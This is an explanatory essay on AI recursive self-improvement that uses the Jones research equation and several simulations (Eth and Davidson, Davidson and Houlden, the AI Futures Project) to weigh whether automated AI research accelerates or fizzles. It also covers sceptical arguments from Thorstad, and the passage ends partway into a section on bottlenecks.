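# AI self-improvement: research feedback against diminishing returns

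## How AI can speed up AI research, and why ideas get harder to find

Recursive self-improvement is any process in which artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to making better AI. A language model that writes some of the code for its successor takes part in such a process, and so would a future system that designed its successor with no human help. A better AI system is also a better, or at least a cheaper, AI researcher, so each improvement can bring the next one sooner. But people find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more effort. Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down as machines take over more of the research depends on which effect is stronger, and economists can compare the two with a fairly simple equation.

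Writers disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that improves itself autonomously. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the first, broad meaning in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might arrive. The broad meaning is useful because it includes processes whose gains soon peter out, so using the term doesn't assume that the gains will last.

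Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the stronger idea self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress whose growth rate keeps rising even though no outside input, such as human labour or computing power, is growing. "Growth rate" means percentage growth, so a quantity that grows by 50 percent, then 60, then 75 is accelerating, while one that grows by 50 percent every year is not, even though it adds a larger amount each year. Full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can do every task of human AI researchers, does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because fully automated research could still make slower and slower progress.

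### Good's argument, and what it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The paper opens with his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

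Even if each machine designs a better successor, an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because each step could take a long time. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input slows the loop.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the gap with a small example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, one AI researcher runs on a fixed set of computers and writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, it has learned enough to halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, so the same computers can now run two. The next halving takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each system designs a more efficient successor,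 as in Good's argument, but each halving takes longer than the last.

Progress speeds up instead of slowing down if each halving takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, rather than three times as many. The second halving then takes a month and a half, and the third little more than a month. Each interval is a quarter shorter than the one before, so their sum never exceeds eight months. Both cases have diminishing returns, but the intervals shrink only if the number of available researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

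Early writers often ignored the fact that ideas get harder to find. Ord describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, in which computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the engineering. From then on, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the engineers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The model assumes that the hundredth doubling takes no more thought than the first. In practice, chip-makers have needed more and more labour and capital to keep up their pace.

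The debate that followed was largely about that missing term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it. In 2008 he debated the idea at length with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one system could outpace the rest of the world because he expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across many firms. In 2013 Yudkowsky put the question in economic terms, asking what return a mind gets when it reinvests its abilities in improving itself. He drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as a fraction: the effort and skill applied to the system ("optimisation power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). The fraction states the problem well,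 but it gives a speed only if someone can put numbers in it, and the arguments of the time could not narrow the range much. According to Davidson and Tom Houlden's summary in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Yudkowsky expected an explosion lasting anything from seconds to years, while Bostrom was uncertain but found a transition of days or weeks plausible.

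### What improves when AI improves

To put numbers in the fraction, we have to specify what is improving. AI progress has two broad sources. One is computing power, or compute, which grows when developers buy more chips or chip designers make better ones. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working computer code and translate between languages, tasks on which GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense.

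The other source is software, which in this literature covers everything except the hardware. It includes the architecture of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the selection of training data, and the later fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also includes scaffolding, the ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in several steps. Software matters especially to the feedback argument because it can improve without new chips. An automated researcher that finds a better training method can use it on existing hardware. Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the hypothetical case in which better software produces self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of hardware.

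Software efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability. If a new training method produces a model as capable as last year's with a third of the compute, A has tripled. In a long-run example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled roughly every nine months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A. If a company doubles its training compute while A triples, its effective compute grows sixfold.

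Although the definition is clear, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold growth a year, for the first training phase (pretraining) of small models, to tenfold growth a year, for the whole process of building a model. The estimates differ partly because they count different things.

Much software progress gives AI new capabilities instead of letting it do the same work more efficiently, and this kind of progress is harder to measure. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold informative conversations, and nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency that was worth. Eth and Davidson count a new capability as one doubling if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the unit is very hard to observe. Developers can also trade one kind of gain for the other. OpenAI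 took most of the benefit of GPT-3.5 Turbo as lower cost, and most of the benefit of GPT-4 as greater ability.

### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the way research effort turns into better technology. Jones had the productivity of a whole economy in mind. Economists have since applied versions of his equation to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, and now to AI software, where it reads:

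dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is how much software efficiency rises per unit of time. L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for researcher productivity. δ affects how fast efficiency rises but not whether that pace changes.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most one, accounts for duplicated work. Researchers who work at the same time pursue the same ideas and spend part of the day coordinating, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. With λ = 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, so a laboratory must quadruple its staff to double its output.

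The exponent β (beta) covers the depletion of easy ideas, or "fishing out". Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β were zero, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.5, the same team's annual percentage gain halves by the time A has quadrupled, and with β = 2 it falls to a sixteenth of its initial value.

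For any β above zero, then, a fixed team slows down. Technology in rich countries nevertheless grew fairly steadily through the 20th century, and Jones's explanation was that the number of researchers kept growing too. The equation gives the exact terms of that bargain. The growth rate of A stays constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which requires λ times the growth rate of labour to equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, this is:

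growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L = λ/β

This ratio is the returns to research, r. If research effort doubles every year and software efficiency doubles twice every year, r is 2. Eth and Davidson define r slightly differently, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Under steady growth, both definitions give the same value because cumulative research grows at the same rate as yearly effort.

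Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the name "returns to research effort" to a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. They also show that the ratio r gets so much attention because it, rather than λ or β alone, determines the long-run behaviour of growth models built on this equation.

The theoretical case for the equation is decent. A good idea typically improves software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, and if the difficulty of the remaining problems is spread over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of total research should yield a roughly constant number of doublings in performance. Many industries show a similar regularity between cumulative production and falling costs. The direct evidence is thinner. When Erdil and colleagues tested the equation on the productivity of the United States economy, they could not rule out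 that measured research effort had no influence on productivity. This doesn't prove that research is useless, because both productivity and the relevant effort are hard to measure. But it does mean that economists use the equation more as a sensible default than as an established law, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a mistake here could overturn their analysis.

### When AI supplies the labour

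In Jones's setting L is human, and it grows only as fast as employers can find and hire people. Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed amount of computing power C. The number of AI researchers that C can support depends on how little computing power each one needs, so in the simplest version

L = C · A

Double A, and the same computers run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the Jones equation gives:

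dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A once more:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since C is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side, and the sign of its exponent determines whether the growth rate rises or falls as A increases. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises, and progress accelerates without outside help. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. The condition λ > β is the same as r > 1, since r = λ/β.

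The meaning of r gives the same result without algebra. With r = 2, steady software progress requires research effort to grow half as fast as software does. Once AI is the workforce, effort grows as fast as software, which is twice what steady progress requires, so progress speeds up. With r = 0.5, steady progress would require effort to grow twice as fast as software. The automated workforce grows only as fast as software, so progress slows down.

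Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. A one percent rise in A affects further progress in two ways. It changes what is left to find, which contributes 1−β percent, and it enlarges the AI workforce, which contributes λ percent. Progress accelerates only if these add up to more than one percent, which again reduces to λ > β. Their version is more general because it also works if the elasticities change over time, as they probably would. Self-sustaining acceleration can therefore end, and Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary episodes "growth spurts".

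Ord uses r for the exponent on A, 1+λ−β, whereas here r always means the returns to research, λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at one, so a mix-up is easy to miss, but their values generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and the returns to research are 2. With λ = 1 and β = 2, Ord's r is zero and the returns to research are 0.5.

The step L = C·A also assumes that training and running AI systems become more efficient at the same rate. A is defined by the compute needed to *train* a system, but the number of researchers depends on the compute needed to *run* one. Eth and Davidson judged that both kinds of efficiency were doubling about every six months, but the two rates could differ.

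The substitution also treats progress as adding more copies of the same researcher. Ord says this makes it a model of a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and he regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become smarter. That is a fair point, but the simple equation also leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model, and both omissions make the feedback loop look stronger.

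### Three shapes of growth

With C fixed, the equation allows three kinds of curve.

If r is below one, growth is slower than exponential. A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. This includes straight-line growth, which occurs when λ = 1 and β = 2, and curves that bend upwards, such as A growing with the square of time.

If r is exactly one, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Economists call this a knife-edge case because even a slight change in λ or β would end the exponential growth. Eth and Davidson suggest that growth might stay exponential anyway if people put up barriers whenever progress felt too fast and removed them whenever it felt too slow.

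If r is above one, growth is hyperbolic. The doublings come closer and closer together, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Take λ = 1 and β = 0.5. Halfway to that date, A is four times its starting value. When nine tenths of the time has passed it is 100 times the starting value, and at 99 hundredths it is 10,000 times. Most of the growth crowds into the last moments. (Other equations give growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity.)

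Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord compares it to singularities in physics, which physicists often treat as signs of where a model must break down and something it omits must take over. Exponential curves have a milder form of this problem. A population of bacteria grows exponentially only until it runs short of food, but biologists still find the exponential useful for the early part. Likewise, a hyperbola could describe AI progress well over many orders of magnitude before breaking down.

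Davidson and Houlden build the breakdown into their model. They assume a ceiling on how good software can get for a given amount of hardware, and they lower r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero at that ceiling. Acceleration then ends well before the ceiling, when r drops below one.

### How much faster is each doubling?

Knowing that r is above one tells us that progress accelerates. It doesn't tell us whether anyone would notice. For that one needs the ratio between one doubling time and the next. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so once A has doubled, everything runs 2^(λ−β) times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

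2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. Forethought's simulation of automated research uses the same formula, with one additional parameter for the share of progress that comes from thinking as opposed to experiments.

The table shows how much the answer can vary across three cases. In each case, the first doubling takes one month and r stays constant. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

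| λ | r | β | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 times as long | 85 years | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.94 times as long | 7.8 months | 17.8 months |

In the first case, the time per doubling halves after every two doublings. The intervals form a geometric series (1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + ...) whose infinite sum is 3.4 times the first term. Most people who talk about an intelligence explosion have this pattern in mind. Solomonoff's model of runaway computers is more extreme, because it amounts to setting λ = 1 and β = 0.

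The second case has the same λ but a quarter of the returns, so successive doublings take one, two, four and eight months. This growth is linear, because the absolute gain is the same every month and is therefore a shrinking percentage of the total.

The third case is especially important to remember when reading estimates of r. It is above the threshold, so its acceleration is by definition self-sustaining, and in the ideal model it also reaches infinity. But each doubling is only 6 percent quicker than the last. The time per doubling falls by half only after twelve doublings, when software is about 4,000 times as efficient as at the start. Ten doublings take 7.8 months, compared with ten months under plain exponential growth. An observer with noisy data could easily fail to distinguish the two.

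The acceleration is mild partly because of λ. With the same r of 1.2 but λ = 1, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last, and the whole series would take about nine months instead of nearly 18. So λ also affects how fast progress accelerates, though only r determines whether it accelerates at all.

Progress can still be fast at first when r is below one. Eth and Davidson give an example with λ = 1, r = 0.7 and an initial doubling time of one month. Each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, so the second takes 41 days and the next three take 55, 74 and 100. This is a fizzle, but software would still become about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

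## The case that software research alone could bring rapid acceleration

The fizzle in that last example starts with software efficiency doubling every month, although Eth and Davidson estimate that the actual doubling time in 2025 was about six months. Most of the difference comes from full automation, because they expect progress to jump when AI takes over all the research. They then ask whether progress would keep getting faster after the jump, which it doesn't in the fizzle.

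### The jump at full automation

Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training is over, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. They expected this number to reach many millions within a few years, because it rises as models get larger.

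If each copy of an AI system works as well as a top human researcher, the developer gains the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software, and most don't work on the most advanced systems.

The weak point is the assumption that one copy of an AI does the work of one researcher. Reasoning models do better when they think for longer, so the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds to do what a person does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson reply that efficiency gains would soon reduce the computing time needed. But a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings of efficiency, or five years at one doubling every six months. Their reply is strongest if the first systems aren't that slow, or if research has already sped up by then.

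Their rough guess is that full automation would cut the doubling time from six months to a month or two. In the Jones equation, full automation is a sudden rise in L, the research workforce. If L grows a hundredfold and λ is 0.5, software progress at first becomes ten times as fast whatever the value of β, which affects the pace only later, as the easy ideas run out.

Some of the acceleration would come before the last research task was automated, because AI that could do most of the tasks would let people spend all their time on the rest.

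### After the jump

If r is 3 instead of 0.7 in the same example, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r never fell, infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total.

Each software gain can enlarge the AI workforce or make it more capable, and Eth and Davidson think greater capability has mattered more. They point out that most of the growth in AI's economic importance over the past decade came from new abilities rather than from doing existing tasks more cheaply.

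They think r could exceed one mainly because AI software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. They acknowledge that research also needs computing power for experiments and that each new model takes months to train, but they think automated researchers could find ways around both constraints. They also see no reason for the ceiling on software to lie just above human level. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, which doesn't imply that they are near the upper limit of intelligence.

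The argument relies on ordinary improvements, of the kind researchers already make, feeding back into the research, and does not require a sudden breakthrough. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress, but they add that nobody can be confident either way.

Holding the number of chips fixed makes the test harder to pass, since developers would probably keep buying more. It also matters for policy, because most proposals for governing advanced AI rely on hardware, for example by tracking chips or requiring safety tests for models above a certain amount of training compute. Rapid software progress on existing chips would soon make such thresholds obsolete. Even the fizzle would be a concern, because its first year would produce roughly as much progress as software and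 hardware together produced in 2025, and it would start from AI that can already do all AI research.

### A simulation with four uncertain inputs

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden used a simulation to estimate probabilities for the argument. The simulation starts at full automation and keeps computing power constant. "Full automation" could mean one slightly better AI system per researcher or a million much better ones, so they define it as 30 equally capable AI systems replacing each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900.

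The first input is how much faster software progress becomes at that moment. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert that average into a tenfold speed-up of software progress, because they attribute half of all recent progress to software. When the surveyed researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the total came to 28. A third estimate, of 21, starts from interviews in which researchers expected to work 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power.

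In a simple growth model, research progresses 15 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers who each think 30 times as fast. The additional researchers alone make progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for experiments. Faster thinking alone makes it 5.5 times as fast, a larger gain because it doesn't add duplicated work.

Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than most of these estimates because they expect earlier AI systems to have already made some of the easy gains. Their caution seems right, because the higher figures come from the opinions of a few people and from a model that nobody has tested at anything close to 900 times the labour.

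The other three inputs are r, the distance to the limits of software, and the returns to parallel labour. The median r of 1.2 is an adjusted version of a single estimate for image-recognition research. The distance to the limits comes from a comparison with human learning and a good deal of guesswork. Returns to parallel labour, written p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the number of researchers doubles overnight. Its median is 0.3, so twice as many researchers would make progress 23 percent faster. This low figure combines a λ of 0.6 with the assumption that thinking and experiments each contribute half of software progress. Davidson and Houlden reduce λ in the same way when they calculate r, because the chips available for experiments don't increase with the workforce.

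The simulation then moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Its units count greater capability as extra copies, and by that measure software had recently been doubling every three months. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes 11 days. The length of each later doubling follows from the Jones equation as before, with p in place of λ, and r falls by the same amount with each doubling.

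With every input at its median, the second doubling takes 97 percent as long as the first. After about 15 doublings and five months, r falls to one and the acceleration ends, with progress a third faster than at the start. The first year brings about 4.4 years' worth of AI progress at the recent overall rate, compared with four if the pace had stayed constant after the jump.

### What the simulation found

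Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. In 57 percent of the runs, more than three years of progress happened within a single year, and in 18 percent, more than ten years did. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Software had recently supplied only half of all progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

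The one-year results are close to what the initial speed-up alone would produce, because over a year the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, making three years of progress in one would require a speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60 percent chance under the chosen range. Making ten years of progress would require a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17 percent chance.

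The effect of feedback is much clearer over four months. In the simulation, three years of progress fits into four months 41 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent if the pace stayed constant after the jump. Ten years fits into four months 12 percent of the time, which the jump alone could not produce within the chosen range. Someone who accepts the jump but doubts the acceleration could still accept the headline figures for one year, but the chance of a much more sudden change depends on r.

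Davidson and Houlden chart the effects of varying the inputs, but they don't formally rank the inputs. The last two columns of the table give the results of their formulas when one input is at one end of its range and the other three are at their medians. Eight doublings of software count as one year of overall progress.

| Input | Range | Median | Progress in first year at low end | Progress in first year at high end |
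|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 11 years |
| Distance to software limits, in years of recent overall progress | 6 to 16 | 11 | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 years | 4.6 years |

The returns to research affect the result most. At the top of the range, software reaches its limit within the first year, and at the bottom the jump has largely faded within months. The initial speed-up has the second-largest effect. Doubling it halves the time to every later event, but the first year's total less than doubles because returns fall. Returns to parallel labour hardly matter while r is close to one, and Davidson and Houlden also call this input less important.

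The distance to the limits makes little difference in the table because progress at the median r doesn't get near them within a year, but it matters much more for the extreme outcomes. If the limits are only six years of progress away, no speed-up can produce ten. Davidson and Houlden think ten years of progress in one year would probably require distant limits and an r that stays high until software gets close to them. They rule out thirty years of progress in one year unless the efficiency gains turn out to be enormous or a new kind of AI replaces the present one.

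They call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, and single out the distance to the limits as a massive uncertainty. The model assumes that progress follows smooth trends, so it underestimates both the chance of a radical new approach and the chance that the current one stops producing gains soon after full automation. It also assumes that nobody pauses to check the safety of each new system or to work out what it does.

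Starting the simulation at full automation causes another problem. If earlier AI had already made research ten times as fast, it would have used up many of the improvements that the simulation leaves for later. Davidson and Houlden therefore tried a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years of progress in one rose from 20 to 32 percent. They suspect the increase came from the higher r and more distant limits they gave this version to reflect its earlier starting point. A change of this size is a good reason to treat the 20 percent figure as very rough.

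### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their own simulation gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median one behind *AI 2027*.

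In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the calculations behind the scenario with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which starts from present-day AI and has three stages. AI first automates coding, until an "automated coder" can replace a company's entire coding staff. It then gets better at the rest of research, until a "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best people in the field and research is fully automated, with no need for human researchers. In the last stage, AI improves itself towards superintelligence, which the model defines as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

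The main addition in the AI Futures Project's model is research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Once AI does all the coding, further gains in coding skill help less and less, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into extra copies of the same researcher, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit. Its model also lets computing power grow during the intelligence explosion, while theirs holds it constant.

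The AI Futures Project tests whether the feedback could sustain itself by asking what would happen after full automation if only research taste improved. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to the pace of research would take 20 percent longer than the last, so progress would slow down. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. Davidson and Houlden put the probability of the corresponding condition, r above one, at about 60 percent, but their test counts every kind of software improvement. The AI Futures Project's estimate depends heavily on how quickly AI's taste improves. The project based that rate on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures, and nobody knows whether taste will follow the same pattern.

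Superintelligence can still arrive if the feedback falls short, because growing computing power and better coding also contribute to progress. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 43 percent chance that it follows within three. Lifland raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move into research that needs fewer experiments.

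Those periods begin when AI can do all the coding, which happens before it can do all the research, so the time from full automation of research to superintelligence is shorter. In the fastest simulations it is a few months. In others, the acceleration dies out and superintelligence isn't reached until more computing power is available.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the model, trusts it less on this last stage than on the dates of the earlier ones. He thinks disagreements about how to model the explosion matter more than evidence about any single input. The dates have problems too. The model's original version extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one assumption about this trend could move the predicted arrival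 of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, although the three forecasters' own medians still ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. They also made the model simulate the training a new system needs before it can use a software improvement, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast intelligence explosion.

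Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. An effect that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model.

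All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. That milestone falls short of superintelligence, but AI would have to reach it from its November 2026 level in little more than a year. The forecasters also cite a new toy model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration.

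This is a large revision to base mainly on one estimate, especially since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had been wrong, and they published quickly, warning that the new calculations might contain errors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He noted that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can dramatically change the date people extrapolate from it.

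## The case that unautomated work and diminishing returns keep progress gradual

The forecasts for 2027 assume that a recent acceleration will continue, and forecasters have been wrong about this kind of trend before. World population grew so fast for much of the 20th century that a well-known 1960 model, which assumed hyperbolic growth, projected it would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) to warn that a quantity accelerating today can stop accelerating before it has grown a thousandfold.

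### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will get smarter at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Ordinary exponential growth would often be too slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, and even doubling every two years would take 20 years to get there. Most accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth and depend on it lasting.

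Thorstad considers this assumption improbable from the outset and thinks its defenders have offered too little evidence for it. In 2010, for example, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in the systems people design. His example was Alan Turing, whose abilities led to the computer, while an average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example covers one moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

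Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because discoveries get harder to find as a field advances, as the Jones equation assumes. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, in line with Moore's law, only by using vastly more labour and capital. AI systems doing research might handle a large body of knowledge better than people do, but Thorstad argues that the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them.

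Only some of this applies to a growing AI workforce. Thorstad explains in a footnote that his claim is about how much progress a fixed amount of research produces, not how much research AI would supply. In the notation of the Jones equation, he is arguing that β is above zero, and Eth and Davidson agree. Their condition for acceleration is that β is smaller than λ, which depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Evidence that ideas get harder to find is not enough to show whether that condition holds.

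A field can have steeply falling research productivity and still accelerate if its products take over the research. In Thorstad's own semiconductor example, Moore's law implies about 21 doublings in transistor counts between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That puts the returns to research at roughly 5, far above the threshold of one, even though research productivity fell dramatically. However, doubling the number of transistors never doubled the number of chip engineers. The figure is also not an estimate for AI software, where the returns look lower and are much less certain.

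Part of the disagreement depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage or absolute terms. Thorstad (2022), in the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth only by assuming that a system becomes easier to improve as its intelligence rises. Bostrom supported this with Moore's law, assuming that the effort behind it had stayed roughly constant, and Thorstad is right that it hadn't. But Bostrom's formula is an extreme case, equivalent to setting β to zero. If β is 0.5 instead, a fixed team's percentage gain shrinks as software improves, but its absolute gain grows. With λ = 1, any β below one gives hyperbolic growth, so Thorstad's objection defeats Bostrom's version but not versions with β between zero and one.

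### Do copies of a researcher add up?

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors on the best chips, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which is hard to believe.

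Eth and Davidson's basic model avoids this problem by counting copies of AI researchers, whether or not the AIs have become more intelligent. It relies on the assumption that these copies are as useful as the same number of different people.

In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to philosophical sceptics by Davidson and a co-author who posts as cdkg, one commenter objected that each new human researcher brings different ideas, training and background, while each AI is an identical clone. cdkg replied by imagining a laboratory that can duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies start out identical but, like other engineers, can retrain and come up with new ideas. A laboratory that hired more people instead would soon have to accept candidates who are worse than Ava. The commenter conceded that a few more Avas would help, but thought a company staffed entirely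 by Avas would have all her blind spots.

Suppose that, in the equation, each doubling of effective compute adds only γ (gamma) doublings of useful research effort, with γ below one. Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds 1/γ. With γ = 0.8, the threshold is 1.25, slightly above the median r of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The parameter λ already covers some of this loss because it accounts for duplicated work, but its usual values are for teams of people who differ from one another.

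Thorstad also worries about physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if too much energy flows through them. These limits apply to hardware, which the software argument already assumes is fixed.

### Weak links

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the software argument, because a single slow step can hold back everything else. Thorstad takes this point from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

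Suppose a research project consists of steps that have to follow one another in fixed proportions. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly, the other 10 percent still takes as long as before, so the project is ten times as fast. If AI does half the work instantly, the project is only twice as fast. More generally, if AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, the speed-up is:

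1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI does it instantly | Speed-up if AI does it ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

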